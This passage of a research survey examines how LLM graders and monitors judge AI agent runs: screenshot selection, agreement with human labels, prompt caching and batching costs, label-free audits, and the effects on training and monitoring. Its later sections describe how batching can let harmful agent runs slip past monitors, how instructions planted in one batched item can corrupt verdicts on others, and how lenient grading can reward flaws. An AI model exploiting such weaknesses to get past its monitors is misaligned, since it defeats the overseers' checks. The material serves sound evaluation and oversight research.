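This kind of selection focuses the grader's attention, but grading still takes many model calls because a model looks at every screenshot. For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the system made 65 calls.

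### The Universal Verifier's agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the graders on 140 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The table shows how well the graders' verdicts on whether the agent achieved the goal matched human labels. The results for the Universal Verifier with GPT-4o and o4-mini come from a separate test on the same runs.

| System | Model | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
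|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 0.53 | 36% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 0.59 | 15% | 25% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

With GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones. That may be acceptable when verdicts serve as training rewards, since passing a failed run rewards failure, while rejecting a successful one mainly wastes it. It is less suitable for measuring how capable an agent is.

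The Universal Verifier had the higher kappa in every comparison with the same model, so the stronger model alone does not explain its lead. GPT-5.2 made the other two systems stricter. They passed fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones, and WebJudge's kappa fell. The Universal Verifier's very low false positive rate does depend on the model, however, since with GPT-4o it passed 36% of failed runs.

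Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to the way the system scores screenshots, but their comparison does not isolate that feature. The systems also differ in how they use the action log and the final answer, and in whether they check for side effects. The researchers also say, anecdotally, that better rubrics accounted for about half the gain in kappa during development. In one task, the agent had to find a concert and songs by its performers. An early rubric deducted points for missing ticket information and web links, which the user had not asked for, and the run failed with 5 out of 9. Under the improved rubric, it passed with 5 out of 6.

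On the 140 runs, the Universal Verifier also had two advantages that the rival systems lacked. Its developers refined it over 32 experiments by measuring its agreement with labels on these same runs, and the human labelers followed the principles that guided its design.

A second test used 106 runs labeled by outside annotators. When all three systems used GPT-5.2, kappa was 0.58 for the Universal Verifier, 0.36 for WebVoyager and 0.31 for WebJudge. But the annotators had settled on these labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasoning. Against their earlier labels, its kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had considered successful. The annotators' agreement with one another at that stage was 0.57. The paper's claim that the system agrees with people as well as they agree with one another therefore holds only for labels its own output had influenced.

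After seeing that output, the annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments about whether the agent had succeeded. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure, in agreement with the Universal Verifier. Some of these were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at UPS locations because it sounded plausible, then found that no screenshot showed them. In another run, the annotator had missed a cheaper Porsche that was visible in the search results.

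But people may also defer to a detailed explanation that is wrong. The experiment could have tested this by including some deliberately wrong verdicts with convincing reasons. Without this test, it cannot show how many of the 34 changes were corrections. Labels collected this way may be more accurate, but they are not an independent standard for judging the grader that influenced them.

The choice of grader can also change how capable an agent appears. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own grader and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. If the Universal Verifier made errors at the same rates as on the 140 runs, the true success rate would be (0.379 − 0.01)/(0.68 − 0.01), or about 55%. This estimate is rough because error rates can differ between benchmarks, but it suggests that neither grader's figure is accurate.

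### Graders that open screenshots themselves

A grader can also choose what to look at. Lù and colleagues compared this with giving the model the full record in one call. In the one-call version, each step had its action and a screenshot shrunk to 512 × 332 pixels. For some models, the researchers merged groups of four consecutive screenshots into 2 × 2 mosaics to shorten the input. In the other version, the model worked inside a coding-agent program such as OpenAI's Codex, where it read a text file with the instruction and actions and chose which screenshots to open.

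The table gives balanced accuracy on the benchmark's 528 hard tasks for six of the eight models tested both ways. The number of screenshots opened is an average over all 1,373 tasks.

| Model | Merged screenshots in one-call version | Full record in one call | Inspection with tools | Screenshots opened with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
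| GPT-5.4 mini | No | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Yes | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Yes | 69.5% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

GPT-5.5 gained the most from tools, accepting more successful runs and rejecting more failed ones. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, mainly because it accepted only 75.3% of successful runs, down from 93.8%. It opened about six screenshots per task, so it may have treated evidence it had not looked for as missing. Gemma 4 31B opened only one, the minimum the prompt requested.

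The two best one-call graders both received merged screenshots, so merging does not rule out good results. But no model was tested both with and without merging, so its effect is unknown.

Lù and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of screenshot selection, because the program that runs the model also changes. The program can have a large effect on the score. With the same prompt and recordings, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands.

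Graders that choose what to open can still miss side effects. In one recording, the agent posted to an all-staff channel, which the instruction had not requested. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the benchmark's runs with unrequested side effects, even GPT-5.5 rejected the run and correctly named the side effect as the reason only 24.1% of the time. A grader may stop looking once it has found the requested result.

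VeriCUA gives the grader a more structured search, in which it skims the recording, writes a rubric, and then opens and enlarges screenshots to look for evidence for and against each requirement. On OSReward's hard cases, VeriCUA's accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 65.7% for the best of three other systems using the same Gemini model. Those systems received between three and eight screenshots per run, and two of them were simplified versions of the originals.

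On the full OSReward set, however, VeriCUA with this search was only slightly more accurate than one call to the same model with the last five screenshots (87.2% compared with 87.0%), and its balanced accuracy was lower (86.3% compared with 88.2%). On the hard cases, VeriCUA led by 13.4 points in accuracy but only 3.1 in balanced accuracy. The extra search therefore seems most worthwhile for runs already known to be difficult.

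The cleanest test of selecting evidence comes from personal-assistant agents, whose records are event logs rather than screenshots. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a grader called Sauron that retrieves small parts of the log and of the final data as it needs them. They then put the whole log in the prompt, keeping the rest of the system the same. From 0.96, F1, which combines precision and recall in finding unmet criteria, rose by only 0.01, while the cost tripled. Removing access to the log lowered F1 by 0.15.

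In this system, selection saved money with almost no loss of accuracy, but it did not improve the verdicts. Two rival graders that received the whole log still did much worse than Sauron at detecting planted failures, so access to the evidence was not enough to detect them reliably. The typical log had only 53 events, so the result may not carry over to hundreds of screenshots.

A fuller record can mislead a grader if it includes the agent's own account. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) tested three open models on whether an event, such as a woman drinking from a mug, appeared in a generated video. When the models also saw the agent's account of its work, they accepted 78–90% of clips in which the event was visibly missing. The Universal Verifier guards against this error by giving screenshots precedence over the agent's claims, and VeriCUA does so by not letting a claim alone satisfy a requirement.

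### Evidence that the screenshots do not contain

Some failures leave no clear trace in any screenshot, so no method of selecting screenshots can reveal them. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet task that required "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells. The agent typed both words into one cell, which looked almost the same on the screen. A program that read the file could detect the mistake immediately.

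OpenComputer has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with a program that checks the final state of the files and software. Wei and colleagues compared these programs with a model that chose the relevant steps for each criterion, looked at their screenshots and could request more. On 120 tasks with human labels, the model reached the right verdict on 95 and the programs on 113.

Much of the programs' lead came from careful debugging. Wei and colleagues had used a model's judgments on other runs to find and fix errors in the programs. These fixes raised the programs' agreement with people on the comparison set from 85.2% to 94.1%, while the model agreed with people on 79.2%. Before the fixes, one program had looked for photo tags in the wrong database and failed an agent that had tagged every photo correctly. The benchmark also excludes 17 tasks that needed a visual judgment, such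 as whether an arrow connects the right two boxes. A model might have done better than a program on those tasks.

If VeriCUA has access to the machine after the run, it can read files and databases as well as the screen. On phone tasks, this raised its accuracy from 77.0% to 90.5%. Most of the gain came from successful runs that it could not confirm from the screen alone. With or without this access, it wrongly passed 3 of 41 failed runs. File access also exposed some false successes. In one run, the agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other graders had accepted the run, but the phone's media store showed the extra files.

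A grader can also operate the software to uncover the missing evidence. A different paper with the same main title, *VeriCUA* (2026), studied 33 desktop runs in which the recording did not show the state needed to judge the outcome, but the interface still could. A small model trained for these checks aimed them at relevant evidence 14.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4 did with a prompt alone. The checks require the machine's final state, so a designer who wants them has to save that state as well as the recording.

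## Cost, current practice and audits of compressed pipelines

Item batching is standard advice for saving money. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers who use Claude, suggests putting several messages in one prompt when moderation doesn't have to happen in real time. It warns that larger batches might lead to "a slight decrease in quality" but gives no measurements and leaves developers to find the best batch size by experiment.

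The suggested output format also changes. The model returns a verdict on every message when each prompt contains only one, but lists only the messages that break the rules when a prompt contains several. A message the model overlooked then looks the same as one it judged harmless, so a developer who wants to audit the batches would need to ask for a verdict on each message.

Batching is appealing partly because it lowers costs. Anthropic estimates that using Claude Haiku 5.5 on a platform with a billion posts a month, each about 29 tokens long, would cost $3,610 a month. This covers the posts and the model's replies about the 3% it flags, but not the instructions and the list of forbidden categories. If those take 150 tokens, including them with every post adds $15,000 a month, while including them once per batch of 25 posts adds $600.

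In vendors' documentation, "batch" can also mean a set of separate requests submitted together. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests at once and charges half price for results within 24 hours. The model handles each request independently, so a developer can use this service for single-item grading.

### Input costs with and without a cache

Prompt caching lowers the price of repeated text without combining items in one prompt. The vendor stores its intermediate computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text.

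Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the input cost per item, measured in normally priced tokens. Here $S$ is the number of tokens in the shared text, such as the instructions and rubric, $L$ is the length of one item, $k$ is the batch size, and $c$ is the price of a token read from the cache, as a fraction of the normal input price. The example uses $S$ = 2,000, $L$ = 300, $k$ = 25 and $c$ = 0.1.

| Format | Input cost per item | Example |
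|---|---|---|
| Alone, no cache | $S + L$ | 2,300 |
| Alone, with a cache | $cS + L$ | 500 |
| Batched, no cache | $S/k + L$ | 380 |
| Batched, with a cache | $cS/k + L$ | 308 |

Caching alone gives 90% of the largest possible saving (1,800 of 1,992 tokens) and keeps every item in its own call. Grading single items with a cache costs less than batching $k$ items without one whenever $c < 1/k$, which at $c$ = 0.1 means batches of fewer than ten.

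Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $c$ as 0.1 for most models, but 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.2. At $c = 0.025$, grading an item alone costs 350 tokens in the example, less than the 380 for an uncached batch of 25.

Batching saves the most when the shared prompt is long compared with the items. Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, measured this with three Qwen3 models. In news classification, batches of 16 reduced the shared prompt's part of the total cost from 59.5% to 8.4%, which implies that the total cost per item fell by 56%. On math problems, batches of eight reduced that part from 90.1% to 53.2%, which implies a 79% fall. Accuracy stayed nearly stable below those batch sizes but fell sharply in larger batches, especially for the smallest model. Very large batches sometimes produced repetitive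 or malformed output, which raised the cost again.

### Several criteria for one long trajectory

When a grader checks several criteria against one trajectory, the trajectory is the shared text. For five short criteria and an average coding trajectory from Peng and colleagues' benchmark (49,400 tokens), separate calls that read the trajectory from a cache cost 4,940 tokens per criterion at $c$ = 0.1, ignoring the length of the criteria. Checking all five in one batch costs 9,880 tokens per criterion without the cache and 988 with it.

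These figures assume that the trajectory is already in the cache. Anthropic and OpenAI charge 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for the shortest period, which is 5 minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6. If the trajectory is not yet cached, five separate calls require one write and four reads. These cost 1.25 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.65 times the normal price of reading the trajectory, or the equivalent of about 16,300 tokens per criterion. The uncached batch reads the trajectory once and costs 9,880, so it is cheaper. The figure of 988 applies only if earlier calls have stored the trajectory, for example to check other criteria.

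Caching saves more on longer rubrics. For twenty criteria, separate calls cost about 156,000 tokens in total with a cache and 988,000 without one. The benchmark in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) has 67 to 128 criteria per task, with a median of 104. Checking 104 criteria separately against a 49,400-token trajectory would cost about 571,000 tokens with a cache and 5.1 million without.

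### What the formulas leave out

The formulas omit output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5. If the grader writes 200 tokens of reasoning about each item, this adds the cost of 1,000 input tokens per item to every format. Single-item grading with a cache then costs 15% more than cached batching, instead of 62% more. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly report that grading one criterion per request raises the cost far less than it raises the number of requests.

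Text must also reach a minimum length to be cached. Anthropic's minimum is 512 tokens for its newest models but 2,048 or 4,096 for several older ones, so those older models would not cache the 2,000-token text in the example. The developer would then pay for 2,300 tokens per item again, without getting an error message. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models.

The 150 tokens of moderation instructions are too short for either vendor's cache. OpenAI explains that lengthening a short prompt to reach the minimum can make it cheaper. With Haiku 5.5, a developer could add definitions and examples until the instructions reached 512 tokens. Reading them from the cache would then cost about as much per post as 51 tokens at the normal price. This would cut the extra $15,000 a month to about $5,100 while keeping each post in its own call. The added text could change how strict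 the grader is, so the developer would have to test it.

Shared text must come first, because a difference early in the prompt prevents reuse of anything after it. Anthropic's single-message moderation prompt has the message before the categories, and Xie and Alanwar's prompts have the request after the items, so both would need reordering. A new order can change verdicts, so developers should reorder the prompt before they validate it.

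Requests sent at the same moment may all miss the cache, because a stored text becomes available only after the first response has started. In Anthropic's half-price service, between 30% and 98% of requests typically hit the cache. If each miss incurs the charge for a new write, grading an item alone in the example costs as much as about 270 to 1,060 tokens at normal prices. Requests that contain several items get the same half-price discount.

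### What published graders see

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code written by AI agents faithfully implements research papers. Its grader, GPT-5.5, checked the code against 1,491 claims from 30 papers. A claim might specify a learning rate or the order of two training stages. The grader checked up to four claims per call "for efficiency" and received the two best-matching pieces of evidence from the code for each claim.

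Simple rules, such as checking whether a claim's keywords appeared in the code, also rejected about 30–40% of the claims before any model read them. Across twelve sets of generated code, 7,034 of the 17,892 scores were zero. If every rejected claim received a zero, the rules produced at least three quarters of the zeros. An agent that implemented a step correctly under an unexpected name could therefore have lost the mark without GPT-5.5 seeing the code.

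Hu and colleagues checked 200 scores by hand and agreed with about 87% of them. The disagreements combine the model's own errors with any caused by batching, filtering or selecting evidence, so the check does not show how much these cost-saving steps reduce accuracy.

*MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, takes the opposite approach and gives the grader the agent's complete action history and every screenshot, up to 100. The grader checks one criterion per call. *VeriCUA* lets the grader search a recording but sets tighter limits. It shrinks screenshots to at most 1,288 pixels on the longer side and keeps only the last eight in the model's context. It runs up to three separate searches and stops after two if they agree on every essential requirement, which happens for about two fifths of recordings. With these details, other researchers can test whether a different limit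 would change the verdicts.

The vendors' guides are less informative because they advise customers and do not describe how Anthropic or OpenAI batch, order or shorten evidence for the graders they use in training and monitoring. The guides are therefore weak evidence about the companies' own oversight, though they are good evidence that the companies recommend these methods. A useful disclosure would include the batch size, how items are assigned to batches, the limits on length and images, any filtering before the model runs, and how often verdicts change when these settings change.

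### An audit without labels

Xie and Alanwar recommend that anyone who batches items report how many decisions differ from single-item grading and between two random partitions, alongside the effect of trivial changes to the prompt. None of this requires human labels. For a grader that works in batches of 25, the audit could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of 1,000 real items.
2. Grade each item alone.
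3. Grade the sample twice in batches of 25, using a new random partition each time.
4. Grade the first partition again with renamed items or a slightly reworded instruction. If the model's output is random, also repeat the first partition unchanged.
5. Compare the pass rates, and count how many decisions changed in each direction.

Based on the token figures in the first example, this takes about 1.4 million tokens' worth of input. At Claude Opus 5.5's normal input price of $4 per million, that costs less than $6, plus the output.

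The table shows invented results for a grader that flags harmful comments.

| Comparison | Flagged in the first format | Flagged in the second | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition 1 and partition 2 | 150 | 152 | 110 |
| Partition 1 and the same batches with renamed items | 150 | 150 | 30 |
| Alone and partition 1 | 200 | 150 | 140 |

A new partition changes 11% of decisions, while renaming the items changes 3%, so most of the changes come from the regrouping. The grader flags almost the same number of comments under both partitions, so comparing flag rates alone would have missed those changes.

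Grading comments in batches instead of one at a time removes 95 flags and adds 45. The net loss of 50 reflects a shift in the threshold, which the designer might correct by lowering the cut-off, but that can't restore the right flags to particular comments.

Items in the same batch can influence one another, so the 1,000 decisions are not independent. An auditor should therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling whole batches, as Xie and Alanwar did for their flip rates. The same audit works for other changes that rearrange evidence. For pairwise grading, the audit is the swap test. For criterion batching, it compares the verdicts reached when criteria are graded separately and together.

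### A labeled check for missing evidence

The audit cannot find errors that every format shares. If a crop cuts the unit off a student's answer, the grader may wrongly reject the answer every time, whether it is graded alone or in a batch and whatever the wording. When a pipeline removes evidence, people therefore need to label some cases from the full record and compare those labels with the grader's verdicts on the shortened record.

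Annotators should not see the grader's verdict before giving their own, since it may influence them. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, had an independent annotator judge 872 criteria without seeing the grader's verdicts or reasons, and fixed these labels before comparing them with the grader's. The grader agreed with 91.6% of the labels (kappa 0.710).

Agreement on whole cases was lower because a case passed only if it met every criterion, so one error could reverse the result. If errors were independent, a grader with 91.6% accuracy on each criterion would judge every criterion correctly in only 42% of cases with ten criteria.

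The labeled sample also needs enough failures, including some whose decisive evidence lies where the pipeline might remove it. An auditor can create such failures by altering successful runs. If the auditor plants 60 failures and the grader catches them all, the miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures, all caught. For a filter like the one in *SA-Bench*, the sample should include claims the filter rejected, and the annotators should search all the code instead of only the excerpts the grader received.

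### Consequences for training, monitoring and individuals

The effects of item batching on training are mostly inferred rather than measured. Suppose that GRPO, the training method described earlier, samples eight answers that all deserve to pass, and each passes in 90% of random batches, independently of the others. At least one of them then fails in 57% of groups, and training favors the passing answers over it even though it also deserved to pass.

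Random errors like these partly cancel out over many groups, which may be one reason the measured losses from criterion batching in training were usually small. The effect of a shifted threshold does not cancel out, so if batching makes the grader more lenient about one kind of flaw, training will keep rewarding that flaw, and a model could learn to produce it more often.

In monitoring, harmful cases may be too rare to affect ordinary measures. If 100 of 100,000 agent runs are harmful, and a cheaper format lowers the share of these that the monitor catches from 90% to 70%, the monitor misses 20 more harmful runs, but its accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points. A random audit sample of 1,000 runs would contain about one harmful run, so an auditor of a monitor has to add known harmful cases to the sample.

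Some indirect evidence suggests that batching can hide harmful content. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which GPT-4 labeled violent speech less often in larger batches. They also cite work in which instructions planted in one item corrupted the answers to others. An attacker who controls one item in a monitor's batch might therefore affect the verdict on another. How often this would succeed against a deployed monitor is unknown, but judging each item in a separate call would prevent it.

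For individuals, the problem is unequal treatment between batches, and an appeals process may add to it. If a correct answer passes in only 30% of batches, a student who asks for one regrade in a new random batch raises the chance of passing to 51%, while a student with an equally good answer who doesn't appeal stays at 30%. It would be fairer to regrade every borderline answer in the same format, whether or not the student appeals.

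### Costs and limits of the remedies

The table compares the main remedies. The token costs assume the short items in the first example and leave out output.

| Remedy | Input cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One item per call, with a cache | 500 tokens per item | The grader's own mistakes and its sensitivity to wording |
| Attention mask | Similar to ordinary batching | The same as for single-item grading |
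| Majority of three batched verdicts | 924 tokens per item | Many flips, and consistent errors |
| Escalation of uncertain cases | Depends on how many cases are escalated | Confident mistakes |
| Access to the full record | High for long records | Overlooked evidence, and failures that leave no trace |

Grading each item alone, with a cache, is the simplest way to remove the influence of other items. At these prices, it costs less than grading the item twice in batches (616 tokens). Voting over batches is therefore hard to justify as a way to make verdicts independent, although averaging can improve accuracy on some tasks.

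An attention mask can keep items separate within one call by blocking the model's attention between them, so that each item and its verdict draw only on the shared instructions and that item. The item's name and position number must also not depend on where it appears in the call, or order could still affect the verdict. Xie and Alanwar note that several existing masks separate the items but let the text generated afterward draw on all of them. In a grader, that text includes the verdicts, so those masks would not make the grader separable.

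A correct mask should give the same verdicts as single-item grading with the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences. Using one requires control over how the model computes attention, so it is mainly an option for people who run open models themselves. On their own hardware, reading a stored prefix costs almost nothing, so the mask saves little money compared with separate calls.

Escalation sends a case to a stronger or more expensive grader when the first one is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch tested it with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for the permitted answers and write no explanation. They compared these with three language models that cost between 16 and 357 times as much. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, cost 29 times as much as Jev. At that ratio, escalating a fifth of cases costs about 23% as much as sending every case to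 the second grader.

Escalation is limited because graders often make the same mistakes. When Jev made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, escalation from Jev to these models was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single grader. More expensive models from the same companies did not solve the problem. Escalation therefore saves money but protects poorly against confident errors, which never reach the second grader. Batching makes this worse, because some of the verdicts that change between batches are confident ones.

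Access to the full record helps when the first selection of evidence left out something important, although the grader may still overlook it. Selecting evidence also requires additional calls. In the run with 47 screenshots that Rosset and colleagues describe, 57 of the calls went to scoring screenshots for relevance and extracting evidence from the selected ones. A designer could use selected evidence for most runs and also grade a random share of them from the full record. Comparing the two verdicts would help show when the selection starts to miss important evidence, for example after an update to the agent changes where that evidence appears.
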